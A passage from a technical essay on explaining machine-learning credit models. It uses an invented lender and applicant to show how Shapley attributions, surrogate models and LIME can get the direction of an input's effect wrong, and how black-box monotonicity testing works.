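The calculations so far set one input to the applicant's value and draw the others from the reference, whether or not the combination occurs. *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for Shapley values, objects that the model then has to produce estimates for implausible combinations, a weakness that partial dependence curves share. The alternative is to condition, averaging only over people who share the values already set. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the interventional version, used above, describes how the prediction changes when someone forces an input to a new value, while the conditional version describes how the expected prediction changes when someone learns the input's value.

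The conditional version can make a monotone relation look reversed. Sundararajan and Najmi take the model f = 100x + y and three equally common kinds of people, with (x, y) values of (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The output always rises with y, but for a person with x = 1, the conditional attribution of y is +16.1 when y = 0 and −7.9 when y = 1. Only people with x = 1 have y = 0, so y = 0 implies x = 1, and the attribution assigns y part of the effect of x.

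The same thing happens in the variation of the invented example in which all the thin files use less than 12.5% of their limits. Someone with an ordinary file who uses 10% has an estimate of 5%, which would rise if their utilisation did. The interventional method attributes −4.0 points to this low utilisation. The conditional method attributes +0.8 points to it, because 80% of the people who use so little of their limit have thin files and high estimates. The conditional figure reflects which people use 10% of their limits, and anyone who read it as the effect of utilisation on this applicant's estimate would get the direction wrong.

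Conditioning can even attribute part of a prediction to an input that the model never uses. In Sundararajan and Najmi's linear model of diabetes, seven of the ten inputs had no effect on the output, but the conditional method gave them non-zero attributions. With this method, age could appear among the reasons for a refusal even after the lender had removed it from the model.

According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for nearly every use, while Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditioning in risk management because impossible combinations can inflate the attributions of correlated inputs. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020; a different Chen) argues that the choice depends on the purpose, and that a refused applicant needs the interventional version because it reflects the lender's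 actual model.

Their evidence is a logistic regression on Lending Club loans. They ranked each applicant's inputs by attribution, set the top-ranked inputs to their average values one after another, and recorded the predicted log-odds of default. Interventional attributions lowered it far more than conditional ones did. But in a logistic regression the interventional attribution, on the log-odds scale, is the coefficient times the distance from the average:

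φⱼ = βⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ)

Setting the input to its average therefore removes exactly φⱼ, so the method could hardly have failed. The result supports interventional attributions over conditional ones but doesn't carry over to models with interactions. Ana's utilisation has a positive attribution, but moving it from 0.9 to the average of 0.5 would raise her estimate from 15.5% to 17.5%.

### Limits that no better reading can remove

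Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem is more general than one unlucky case like Ana's. Their theorem covers every method with two properties. The attributions must add up to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction over the reference, and in a model without interactions each input's attribution must depend only on that input's own curve. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

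The theorem concerns someone who sees an attribution and has to decide between two possible behaviours of the model near an applicant, such as rising or falling with utilisation. The person can use any rule, but the rule has to work for every model that the lender might have. Write sensitivity for the worst-case chance of detecting a fall when there is one, and specificity for the worst-case chance of correctly reporting a rise. Then

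specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

and tossing a coin does equally well. The proof works by construction. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution one cares to name, there is a model that has both, because changing the model's output far from the applicant can push the attribution to any value.

The invented lender's example is small enough to show this exactly. Compare its original model with a second invented model in which ordinary files have an estimate of 9.9 − u percent and thin files 11.9 + 4u percent:

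| Invented figures | Original model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 9.85% | 9.85% |
| Ana's estimate | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Attribution of her utilisation | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Attribution of her thin file | +4.95 | +4.95 |
| Her estimate if she used 20% of her limit | 19% | 12.7% |

An applicant who received everything in the first four rows would still not know whether to pay down the card. Paying it down would get Ana approved under the second model but move her further from approval under the original.

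The theorem requires a model class flexible enough to take different shapes in different regions, and a reference that includes people unlike the applicant. Neural networks easily meet the first condition, but strictly linear models do not. In a linear model, the attribution and the applicant's difference from the reference together give the direction. The theorem covers only the worst case, so it does not show whether attributions usually give the right direction.

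Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for simple one-input curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one of credit approvals, and checked the true direction by moving one input up and down by 10% of its range. Shapley values and integrated gradients identified that direction about as well as random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods based on the slope at the applicant's own position sometimes did much better on the tabular data.

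These experiments are a little unfair to attributions. Their rule was to predict a rise whenever the attribution exceeded a threshold, whether the input was above or below its reference value. That rule would fail even for a linear model, where an input that raises risk gets a negative attribution when its value is below the average. People do read attributions this way, so the experiments are a fair warning about current practice, but a reader who knew the reference value might have done better.

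Their remedy is to query the model directly. The lender can find out whether Ana's estimate would fall at 20% utilisation by running the model once more at that utilisation.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, set a much weaker test than identifying a direction. They count an explanation as informative if, on some sample of other applicants, it rules out at least one pattern of predictions that was possible given the applicant's own prediction. Interventional Shapley values fail even this test when the model can be a decision tree of any depth. Such a tree can fit any finite sample exactly inside tiny regions and use the space in between to produce any attributions. The same is true when attributions are available for any finite number of applicants.

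Shapley values fail to show the direction of an input's effect even in additive models. In an additive model, an input's Shapley value is exactly the height of that input's curve above the curve's average. If the curve may be arbitrarily jagged, its height at one point gives no information about its slope.

Shapley values become informative when the recipient knows that the tree has at most K levels of questions. A real boosted model has such a bound, since its trees are shallow and finite in number, but the bound is too loose to be much use. A thousand trees of depth six can be rewritten as a single tree up to 6,000 levels deep, and the proof relies on samples of more than 2^K points, which here means more than 2^6,000. Günther and colleagues also regard informativeness as a minimum requirement, so meeting it would not show that an attribution answers an applicant's question. Their definition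 covers only what an explanation rules out with certainty, and they leave open whether many attributions could make some models unlikely.

Their general advice is to publish facts about the model alongside the explanation. For a lender, the most useful such fact is a proven monotonicity constraint. The applicant then learns the direction from the constraint and doesn't need the attribution for it.

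### Share and direction

A defender of attributions can reply that these results only show the method failing at a task it was never meant to do. A Shapley value gives an input's share of the gap between an estimate and the average, and isn't meant to predict what happens when the input changes. The statement "Ana's estimate is 5.65 points above average, of which the Shapley method assigns 0.7 to utilisation" is true, and it doesn't imply that she should use her card less.

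*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) treats explanations as statistics that summarise a function, much as an average summarises a dataset, and argues that each needs a clear link to a question people have. Counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to change for the prediction to change, have such a link. According to the paper, feature attributions don't, because different methods meant to measure which inputs are important give very different answers.

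It is unclear what Ana's 0.7 is a share of. It is the midpoint between two changes with opposite signs, +3.4 and −2.0, and her estimate never moves by 0.7 points in either order. Supporters defend the formula by pointing to the conditions that lead to it. Sundararajan and Najmi show that baseline Shapley is the only method that meets a particular list of conditions. These include that equivalent inputs get equal credit and that raising an input in a monotone model never lowers its attribution. Replacing the condition on monotone models with one about proportional shares leads to integrated gradients instead. Both lists come from the economics of dividing joint costs fairly. An applicant's inputs have no claim to fair treatment, so the choice between the lists is a convention.

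Shares are still useful to a lender's own staff. An unexpectedly large one can reveal a data error, or an input that has more weight than anyone intended. The difficulty starts when a borrower sees the number and reasonably wants to know what to do about it. Günther and colleagues note that people use explanations to guess how a model behaves at other points. Telling Ana "your utilisation added 0.7 points" could lead her to guess that cutting her utilisation would help, when cutting it to 20% would leave her 3.5 points worse off.

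## Explaining the model through a simpler substitute

An attribution is a single number, so Ana can't use her +0.7 points to work out what her estimate would be at 10% utilisation. A surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the lender's, would give her a formula where she could enter a new utilisation. But a surrogate can match the lender's model closely overall and still be wrong about whether her estimate would rise or fall.

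### Fitting and grading the copy

A global surrogate imitates the whole model. The modeller runs the lender's model on a set of applicants, then fits a linear regression or a small decision tree with those estimates as the target. To measure fidelity, the modeller usually calculates the share of the variance in the estimates that the surrogate reproduces, called R²:

R² = 1 − Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / Σ (f(xᵢ) − f̄)²

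Here f is the lender's model, g is the surrogate and f̄ is the average of the model's estimates. A value of 1 means that the surrogate copies the model exactly, 0 means that it does no better than giving everyone the average, and a negative value means that it does worse. The modeller can also count how often the two models lead to the same decision.

Neither measure uses borrowers' actual outcomes, so a surrogate can be perfectly faithful to a model that predicts badly. Even if the model predicts well, a faithful account of it doesn't show that the world works the same way. Oh and Jin (2026) argue this about scientific models in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*.

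A surrogate with high fidelity can also miss the most valuable part of a model. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates to neural networks. Some had a high R² but missed the network's gains in accuracy over simpler models, and several predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

### The invented lender's surrogates

The simplest useful surrogate for the invented lender has one coefficient for utilisation, one for file type and no interaction. Least squares, the standard fitting method, gives it the average of the model's slopes, 8.5, which is also the slope of the partial dependence line. It also makes each group's line pass through that group's average estimate, 9% for ordinary files and 17.5% for thin ones. The best surrogate of this form is therefore

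- 4.75 + 8.5u percent for ordinary files
- 13.25 + 8.5u percent for thin files.

The substitute accounts for 88% of the variance in the model's outputs and matches 98% of its decisions. But for thin files, the substitute's line rises while the model's line falls, so the substitute gives the wrong direction for every thin-file applicant.

The surrogate's estimate for Ana is 20.9%, and the model's is 15.5%. If she cut her utilisation from 0.9 to 0.1, the surrogate's estimate would fall to 14.1%, below the 15% cutoff, but the model's would rise to 19.5%, and the lender would refuse her again.

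Comparing the two estimates for a particular applicant may not reveal the problem. Both models give 17.5% for someone with a thin file who uses exactly half the limit, but one line has a slope of 8.5 there and the other a slope of −5.

Other simple surrogates do better or worse, depending on the measure:

| Surrogate (invented figures) | Variance reproduced | Decisions reproduced | Direction for thin files |
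|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with one question, about file type | 46% | all | flat |
| Formula without an interaction | 88% | 98% | rises (wrong) |
| Tree with four groups, split by file type and then at 50% utilisation | 86% | all | falls (right) |
| Formula with an interaction | 100% | all | falls (right) |

(The "all" excludes thin files at exactly their limit, which the model approves.) A modeller who chose between the second and third surrogates by R² would pick the one with the wrong direction. If the modeller drops the tree's question that splits thin files by utilisation, R² falls only from 86.4% to 85.3%. Software that removes questions with small gains could therefore easily remove this one, which is the only sign of the reversal.

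### Where the error sits

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, points out that a surrogate's overall error is a weighted average of its errors in each region, so a small region can be badly wrong without much effect on the total. For the formula without an interaction, the mean squared error is

1.69 = 0.9 × 0.19 + 0.1 × 15.19.

Thin files are a tenth of the applicants but account for 90% of the formula's error. Within that group its R² is −6.3, so predicting the group's average of 17.5% for every thin file would match the model far better. If thin files were only 1% of applicants, the best formula of this kind would have an overall R² of 98%, but it would still get the direction of the relation wrong for every thin file.

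The invented lender refuses only people with thin files, because no ordinary file has an estimate above 14%. So everyone who gets an explanation for a refusal belongs to the group where the surrogate is worst, and the 88% figure comes mostly from people the lender approved. A lender that wants to use a surrogate to explain refusals should at least measure its fidelity among the people it refuses.

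Even then, the surrogate's monotonicity would not be evidence that the model is monotone. A linear formula with one coefficient per input is monotone in every input whatever the model does, and so is a tree or network fitted with monotonicity constraints. The sign of each coefficient does depend on the model, but it reflects only the model's average behaviour.

When inputs are correlated, the sign can be wrong even if the model is monotone and the fit is perfect. Suppose another invented model estimates risk as L² + C percent, where L is the number of late payments and C the number of debts that have gone to a collection agency. Risk rises with both. The records contain only three kinds of borrower:

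| Late payments (L) | Collections (C) | Model's estimate | Surrogate, 7L − 5C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 2 | 18% | 18% |

The surrogate has an R² of 100% on these records, yet each collection appears to lower risk by five points. A straight line in late payments can't follow the curve L², so the fit corrects for the curvature by putting a negative weight on collections, which rise more slowly than late payments.

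A constraint on the lender's own model doesn't make the surrogate's advice reliable either. With the constraint from the earlier example, the model gives every thin file an estimate of 17.5%. The best formula without an interaction then gives thin files 13 + 9u, where u is utilisation, and has an R² of 95%. According to this formula, Ana's estimate would fall from 21.1% to 13.9% if she cut her utilisation to 0.1, but the model's estimate would stay at 17.5%.

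### A surrogate for one applicant

If one formula can't follow a complicated model everywhere, it may still follow it near a single applicant. This is the idea behind LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. The software makes thousands of altered copies of the applicant and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear formula that counts the nearest copies most, by minimising

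Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the applicant, z is an altered copy and D is the distance between them. The width σ sets how quickly the weight π falls as D grows. The formula is limited to a few inputs so that a person can read it.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is strongly curved even near the applicant, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest estimating the explanation's faithfulness on the altered copies of the applicant and showing the estimate to the user. They also note that a globally faithful explanation would be locally faithful too, but this holds only when the surrogate matches the model almost perfectly. The invented lender's surrogate is 88% faithful overall, but its faithfulness around Ana is very poor.

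LIME can get Ana's direction right or wrong depending on the kernel width σ. Burger describes the software as drawing categories at the rates found in the data, so 90% of Ana's copies would have ordinary files. Suppose the lender counts a difference in file type as a distance of 1 and fits one coefficient for file type and one for utilisation. With σ = 1, each ordinary-file copy has about 37% of the weight of a thin-file copy at the same utilisation, and the slope for utilisation is +6.5. With σ = 0.5, it has about 2% of the weight, and the slope is −2.9. The slope changes sign at a σ of about 0.59.

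The true slope for Ana is −5. The lender could recover it by keeping her file thin in every copy, but the result would just be her individual curve.

Burger tested local surrogates on a small neural network trained on artificial data with two inputs. All 50 points to be explained lay where the network was almost evenly split between two classes. Burger fitted a logistic regression to 3,000 random points around each one and measured the error on new points. The mean squared error was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 in the innermost region, which held only 4% of the test points. Compared with a constant prediction, the surrogates reduced the error by 74% overall but by 26% close to the point being explained. These were hard cases, since a model's output often changes fastest near its decision boundary, but applicants whom a lender narrowly refuses are also near a boundary.

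In another experiment, Burger used LIME's fitting method to explain a random forest's predictions for 250 people in census data, and varied only how the altered copies were made. Drawing a fresh sample from the same pool of similar people changed the top-ranked input for 8% of the 250. Shuffling each input separately, which breaks the links between inputs, changed it for 20%. Fidelity, measured as squared error on real people nearby, stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066 in these comparisons, so it is little help in choosing between two explanations that name different main factors. LIME's own sampling method changed the top input for 90% of people, and its error was 2.7 times as large. Burger compared the rankings and sizes of coefficients, not their signs, so the experiment doesn't show how often a direction flips.

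The altered copies can also be impossible. In a test on five numerical census inputs, 73% of the copies that Burger made with random noise broke a physical rule, mostly by having negative capital gains or losses. This happened because most people have zero of both, and symmetrical noise makes a zero negative half the time. Card balances are also zero for anyone who doesn't use their card. With a different set of inputs, LIME's own sampler broke such rules only 0.2% of the time, so the problem depends heavily on the data.

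### Equifax's proxy experiment

McBurnett, Turner and colleagues (2021), researchers at the American credit bureau Equifax, tested explaining a lender's neural network scores with a logistic regression. In *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, they built a network that predicts whether a person will fall at least 120 days behind on any loan within two years. They constrained it so that each of its 30 inputs affects the prediction in a fixed direction for every consumer. They then built a logistic regression, which they call the proxy, with the same 30 inputs.

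The two models often gave the same person different scores. Among consumers with a network score of 400, the proxy's scores ranged from 348 to 563, with a median of 424. At a network score of 720, they ranged from 629 to 816, with a median of 694. Higher scores mean lower risk, so the proxy tended to rate the first group as safer than the network did and the second group as riskier.

The proxy gave one input an effect with the wrong sign, and the effects of two others were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The network and the proxy are both monotone, but they move in opposite directions as that first input changes.

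McBurnett and colleagues also compared the reason codes, which are standard phrases naming the factors that lowered an applicant's score. The list of the four inputs that lowered the score most differed between the two models for 95% of consumers. In one example, the network's main reason was the number of debts in collection, while the proxy's was card utilisation, which was not among the network's top four. If that consumer acted on the proxy's reason, they might pay down a card and see little or no change in the score.

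The 95% figure sounds worse than it is, because the researchers counted two lists as different even if they gave the same four reasons with only the third and fourth swapped. They describe another consumer's two lists as having no reason in common, yet both include payments 30 days late, in slightly different wording. The paper doesn't report how often the main reason differed, which would matter more to an applicant.

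Equifax also sells the constrained network, under the name NeuroDecision, and the paper goes on to criticise unconstrained models and conclude in favour of the constrained one. The design of the test favours the constrained network too. The researchers seem to have fitted the proxy to the records of who defaulted, as they would an ordinary scorecard, and not to the network's scores. A surrogate fitted to the scores would probably follow them more closely. The researchers concede that a logistic regression with enough added non-linear terms might reproduce the network, though building it would take an unknown amount of work. The experiment is good evidence against explaining one credit model with another that happens to share its inputs, but weaker evidence against surrogates in general.

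### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin (2018) objects to explaining a black box through a simpler model, writing in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that "explanations must be wrong." If a simple explanation matched the black box everywhere, the lender could use it instead. So any explanation worth having alongside a black box differs from it somewhere. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and people who can't tell whether theirs is one of them have no reason to trust it.

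The first step is hard to dispute for surrogates simple enough to replace the original. The step from agreement to correct explanations is weaker, but correcting it strengthens the case against surrogates, because the rate of agreement on outputs does not limit the share of wrong explanations. The hypothetical lender's formula, for example, agrees with 98% of the model's decisions but has the wrong direction for 10% of applicants.

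Rudin adds that a surrogate can match the model's predictions while using different inputs. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race mattered in the linear model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. The linear model could not show which inputs COMPAS used, though whether the score's effects are fair is a separate question. Similarly, a surrogate for a credit model could give postcode a large coefficient even if the credit model never uses postcodes.

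Philosophers of science have defended simplified explanations by comparing them with scientific models. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, gives the example of the ideal gas law, which falsely assumes that gas molecules never interact. The law is still roughly accurate under many conditions, and learning it helps people understand gases better. Fleisher argues that LIME's linear formulas can also help people see one pattern by leaving out detail. *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* makes a similar case for simple global surrogates, which it compares to the toy models of the natural and social sciences.

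Physicists know when the gas law fails, for example at high pressure. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), people must know where an approximation is accurate and where it breaks down before they can trust it. The invented lender's formula is a fair approximation for ordinary files, where its slope is 8.5 and the true one is 10. The lender could honestly publish it with the note "ordinary files only", but only after finding the thin-file reversal. An applicant who sees only the formula cannot find that reversal.

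Fleisher also limits the defence. He says that if a lender tells an applicant that low income caused a refusal, low income must have caused it. A rough account of the model may help the lender's staff understand it, but the reason given to an applicant has to be true.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees with Fleisher that falsehood alone doesn't make an explanation bad. On the theory of idealisation she uses, a good simplification distorts only things that make no difference to the result. She contrasts the gas law with a Dutch pollution model that cut off nitrogen from roads after 5 km but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the model's makers later removed the cutoff. Sullivan concludes that LIME and Shapley values, as people now use them, don't meet the standard. The invented lender's surrogate fails for the same reason as the Dutch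 model, because it distorts the effect of Ana's card use, which determines how far she is from approval.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) makes a more modest case, treating explanations of scientific models as sources of hypotheses that researchers then have to test. This suits lenders, because their tests are quick to run. The surrogate's rising line suggests that thin-file estimates rise with utilisation, and the lender can refute this by running its model once more on Ana's file. People can also make deliberately misleading explanations, so an outsider has reason to want to run that test too.

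Rudin's remedy is to use models that people can read in the first place, and she proposes that the law sometimes require this. Doing so would sacrifice little accuracy on at least one set of credit data. Rudin and Shaposhnik (2019), in *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, compared eight types of model on 9,871 applications for home-equity credit lines, which FICO had released for a competition. Average accuracy ranged from 70.7% to 72.6%, and logistic regression tied with boosting for the highest. The data have only 23 inputs, though, and a large lender with richer records might see a bigger gap.

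### Summaries with no counterexample

Rudin also suggests calling most explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends", because they describe patterns in a model's outputs rather than how it calculates them. She and Shaposhnik developed a kind of summary that supports a narrower claim than a surrogate does and is always consistent with the records it is based on.

*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) gives an example from the FICO data. The model predicted a high risk of default for all 700 people whose external risk estimate was below 63 and whose revolving debt was above 73% of their limits. The applicant who receives this summary is one of the 700. The summary covers only people who meet both conditions.

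Rudin and Shaposhnik call this a globally consistent summary-explanation. The rule must apply to the applicant, and everyone in the dataset who meets its conditions must have the same prediction from the model. Their algorithm starts with conditions set at the applicant's values, such as "utilisation of at least 90%". It looks for the smallest set of these conditions that excludes everyone who received the opposite prediction. It then loosens the thresholds to cover as many cases as possible without including any of those people.

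On the FICO data, the rules had an average of 2.14 conditions and covered an average of 1,020 people, though 5% of the rules covered 13 or fewer. The algorithm found each rule in under 30 seconds. Peng, Dai and colleagues (2023) relax the requirement of exact consistency so that rules can cover more people, but the lender then has to write "nearly all" instead of "all".

This kind of summary doesn't show whether the model's prediction rises or falls as an input increases. The rule about the 700 people leaves open what the model predicts for someone whose debt is 70% of the limit, or whether paying down a card would help. As Rudin and Shaposhnik note, such a statement would be true even if the model didn't use the input that the statement mentions.

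For Ana, the shortest summary is "our model led us to refuse every past applicant with a thin file". This is true of the invented lender's records, provided that nobody with a thin file was at exactly their limit. The lender could also truthfully write "every past applicant with a thin file who used more than 80% of their limit", but that would make Ana think her card use had counted against her. The preference for fewer conditions rules out this second version.

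When the shortest rule needs a condition, the condition gives some information about direction. Suppose the invented cutoff were 16%, so that the lender approved thin-file applicants who used at least 80% of their limit. The summary for a refused applicant would then be "every past applicant with a thin file who used less than 80% of their limit". The rule would need the second condition because the lender had approved some thin-file applicants with higher utilisation. In a model with many inputs, however, those applicants might also have had higher incomes or longer records, and the rule would not show which difference mattered.

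The rule is also guaranteed to be consistent only with the data used to find it. Under the actual cutoff of 15%, the next person with a thin file might have a card at its limit and an estimate of exactly 15%. The lender would approve that person, and the summary it gave Ana would no longer match its decisions.

In the 2018 paper and its later version, *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), the rules accompany a model that people can already read. Applicants can learn the direction of each input's effect from the model itself, and the summary adds how many earlier applicants in the same position got the same prediction.

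## Testing whether a black box is monotone

Two queries can show that a model is not monotone in utilisation. The tester requests estimates for two applicants who are identical except that the second uses more of the credit limit. If the second estimate is lower, the pair is a counterexample. Anyone who can submit made-up applicants and read the results can run this test, including a regulator or journalist who knows nothing about how the model works.

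It is much harder to show from outside that a model *is* monotone. With utilisation in whole percentages, the invented lender's model has only 202 possible applicants, so a tester could try them all. A model with 30 yes-or-no inputs has more than a billion possible applicants. At that scale some pairs always remain untested, and a tester can rule out a reversal among them only by examining the model's formula, trees or weights.

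Test results also depend on whether the tester sees the model's estimate or only the decision. Applicants usually see only the decision. The invented lender refuses every thin file below 100% utilisation and approves those at exactly 100%, so someone who sees only decisions would find the reversal only by testing a thin file at 100%.

### Random pairs

The simplest test is to draw an applicant at random, raise their utilisation and compare the two estimates. In the invented example, this always exposes the reversal if the applicant has a thin file and never does if the file is ordinary. Each test therefore has a 10% chance of finding the reversal, and the chance that 30 tests all miss it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

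Rarer reversals take more tests to find. If a share p of tests would show a reversal, the chance that n tests all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. If one applicant in 1,000 would show a reversal, that chance falls to 5% after about 3,000 tests. A tester who finds no reversals in n tests can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n, which is 0.1% for 3,000 tests.

This bound holds only for the population that the tester sampled. A tester who generated applicants by choosing every input at random would give half of them thin files, and would measure a violation rate of 50% when the rate among the lender's applicants is 10%. A sample of the lender's existing customers would understate the rate, because the lender has refused nearly everyone with a thin file.

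The bound also doesn't help a named applicant. Three thousand tests that found no violation among people with ordinary files are no evidence about Ana, but her individual curve is, and computing it at every whole percentage of utilisation takes only 101 queries. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) shows how people could use LIME explanations to spot a decision that conflicts with a monotone rule, but notes that individual curves are more direct. Ana would need the curve, because LIME with its wider setting gave her utilisation a slope of +6.5, so she would see no conflict even though her estimate falls as her utilisation rises.

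The tester also has to know exactly what the lender claims. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) describes scorecards in which risk must rise with the number of open loans, except at zero, and calls such exceptions common practice in credit scoring. A test that compared applicants with zero open loans to applicants with one could report this intended exception as a violation.

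### Which two values to compare

Suppose, as an invented example, that an applicant's estimated probability of default rises from 5% to 10% as utilisation goes from 0% to 50%, drops to 4.1% at 51%, and then climbs to 9% at 100%. Comparing the two ends shows a rise. Comparing a random pair of neighbouring whole percentages finds the drop one time in 100, because only one of the 100 steps goes down. Yet about half of the curve's values would have to change to make it monotone.

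*Optimal Unateness Testers for Real-Valued Functions* (2017) describes a better test for a single curve, designed by Ergun and colleagues. The tester picks a target level at random and queries the levels that a binary search for it would visit, starting at the middle of the range and then repeatedly moving to the middle of the half that contains the target. Any two results in the wrong order reveal a violation. Here the search starts at 50%, where the estimate is 10%. If the target is higher, the next query is at about 75%, where the estimate is 6.5%, and the drop reveals the violation. Each round takes at most seven queries and finds the violation about half the time.

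### How many queries theory requires

Computer scientists have studied this problem since 1998 in a field called property testing. In the basic version, the model is a function with n yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. A function is ε-far from monotone if making it monotone would require changing its output on at least a fraction ε of the 2ⁿ possible inputs. A tester must accept monotone functions and reject ε-far ones, each with probability at least two thirds. For a function that is neither, the tester may give either answer.

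The first method, by Goldreich, Goldwasser, Lehman and Ron, was close to the random test above. It picks random pairs that differ in one input, checks their order, and needs at most a constant times n/ε queries, according to *A Polynomial Lower Bound for Testing Monotonicity* (2015). Later methods cut the dependence on n to roughly √n. *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^(1/2) queries* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that no method can do much better, even one that chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. The best previous lower limit for such methods was about the cube root of n.

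For credit models, the older method is probably still better. *A d^(1/2+o(1)) Monotonicity Tester for Boolean Functions on d-Dimensional Hypergrids* (2023) gives a tester that needs roughly √d/ε² queries for d inputs, however many levels each input has. With 30 inputs and ε at 1%, that is about 55,000 queries, against 3,000 for the older method's d/ε. Both figures leave out constants and are only a rough guide, but by this estimate the newer tester would need fewer queries only for models with more than 10,000 inputs.

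Numerical estimates are harder to test than decisions. For d inputs with k levels each, *Optimal bounds for monotonicity and Lipschitz testing over hypercubes and hypergrids* (2012) gives a method that takes about d·log k/ε queries, and Chakrabarty and Seshadhri (2013) proved in *An optimal lower bound for monotonicity testing over hypergrids* that this is the best possible. For 30 inputs with 101 levels each, that is about 20,000 queries at ε = 1%, again ignoring constants. *Domain Reduction for Monotonicity Testing* (2018) notes that no finite number of queries is enough for a numerical output on a continuous input, even with only one input, because log k grows without limit as the levels get finer. Lenders can avoid this by rounding utilisation to whole percentages.

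These guarantees don't cover functions that violate monotonicity without being far from monotone. They also count every possible input equally, however many applicants have it. The invented lender's estimates are almost 50%-far from monotone, since thin files are half of the 202 possible inputs and nearly all their values would have to change. But a reversal that occurs only when ten yes-or-no conditions all hold covers at most one possible input in 1,024, so a tester set at ε = 1% may accept the model. If those conditions tend to occur together, 5% of real applicants could still meet them.

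Distance from monotone also shrinks when the output is a decision. Changing one of the lender's 202 decisions, the approval of a thin file at its limit, would make the decisions monotone, so they are 0.5%-far. A model that refuses fewer than 1% of possible inputs cannot be 1%-far, however erratic the refusals, because changing them all to approvals gives a monotone rule. A newer definition, which Chen, Chen and colleagues also analyse, addresses this by measuring distance relative to the number of inputs that get a "yes" (here, a refusal).

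### Searching where a reversal is likely

Searching for violations where they are likely can work better than testing random pairs of applicants. In *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, Sharma and Wehrheim (2020) choose where to search by fitting a surrogate decision tree to the black box's predictions on some inputs. Their software translates the tree into logical formulas and gives them to a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions or proves that none exist. The conditions describe two applicants who differ only in the chosen inputs and whose predictions are in the wrong order.

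If the solver finds such a pair, the software checks it on the black box itself. A confirmed pair is a counterexample to monotonicity, however poorly the tree approximates the black box. If the black box does not confirm the pair, the software adds the black box's outputs for it to the tree's training data, refits the tree and tries again. To avoid refitting after every failure, it first uses the solver to find variations of the pair, for instance by reversing one of the conditions on the path through the tree.

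The four-group tree from the invented lender's surrogates would expose the reversal. It gives thin files 18.75% below 50% utilisation and 16.25% above, so the solver might return a thin file at 49% and at 51%. The real model gives 17.55% and 17.45%, which confirms the violation. If the modeller had dropped the tree's utilisation split among thin files, which lowers R² by only about one point, the solver would have found no violation, so a clean result shows only that the tree is monotone.

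Sharma and Wehrheim compared this method with two kinds of random testing on 90 models, made by training nine algorithms on ten public datasets, none of them about credit. Each method could try about 1,000 pairs per model. The directed search found violations in 68 models, random testing that spread its pairs widely in 58, and a standard random-testing tool in 42. The directed search missed nine models in which random testing found violations, so at least 77 of the 90 violated monotonicity. All nine were trained on two datasets where the models predicted badly and the trees approximated them poorly.

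That total includes some models that never reverse direction. The researchers chose the expected directions themselves, and eight of the ten logistic regressions failed. One of the eight predicts whether a person earns at least $50,000. A logistic regression with two outcomes always has a single direction for each input, so that model must have had a coefficient with the unexpected sign.

The search also found violations in two of the ten LightGBM models that the researchers had trained with monotonicity constraints. Both kinds of random testing missed them. A proof that a method produces monotone models doesn't cover errors in the code or the user's settings, so lenders have reason to test constrained models too.

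Sometimes a tester can find a violation with a single extra query. If improving an input never lowers the score, no real applicant can score higher than an imaginary ideal applicant with every input at its best value, because improving the real applicant's inputs one at a time would eventually produce the ideal one. McBurnett and colleagues ran this test on an unconstrained XGBoost model of personal loans from a European lender. The ideal applicant scored 964, and they easily found real consumers with higher scores. For one of them, the largest positive contribution to the score came from a high loan payment relative to income.

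The invented lender would pass this check. Its ideal applicant has an ordinary file and an unused card, and the model's estimate for that applicant, 4%, is the lowest it gives. The tester would have to repeat the check among thin files, where applicants with an unused card get the highest estimates.

### Proofs from the inside

Under the invented lender's formula, the slope of the estimate in utilisation is 10 − 15t, and its lowest value is −5, at t = 1. This negative slope fails Chen and Ye's condition for smooth models. The lowest slope is easy to find from this formula but much harder to find in a complicated model.

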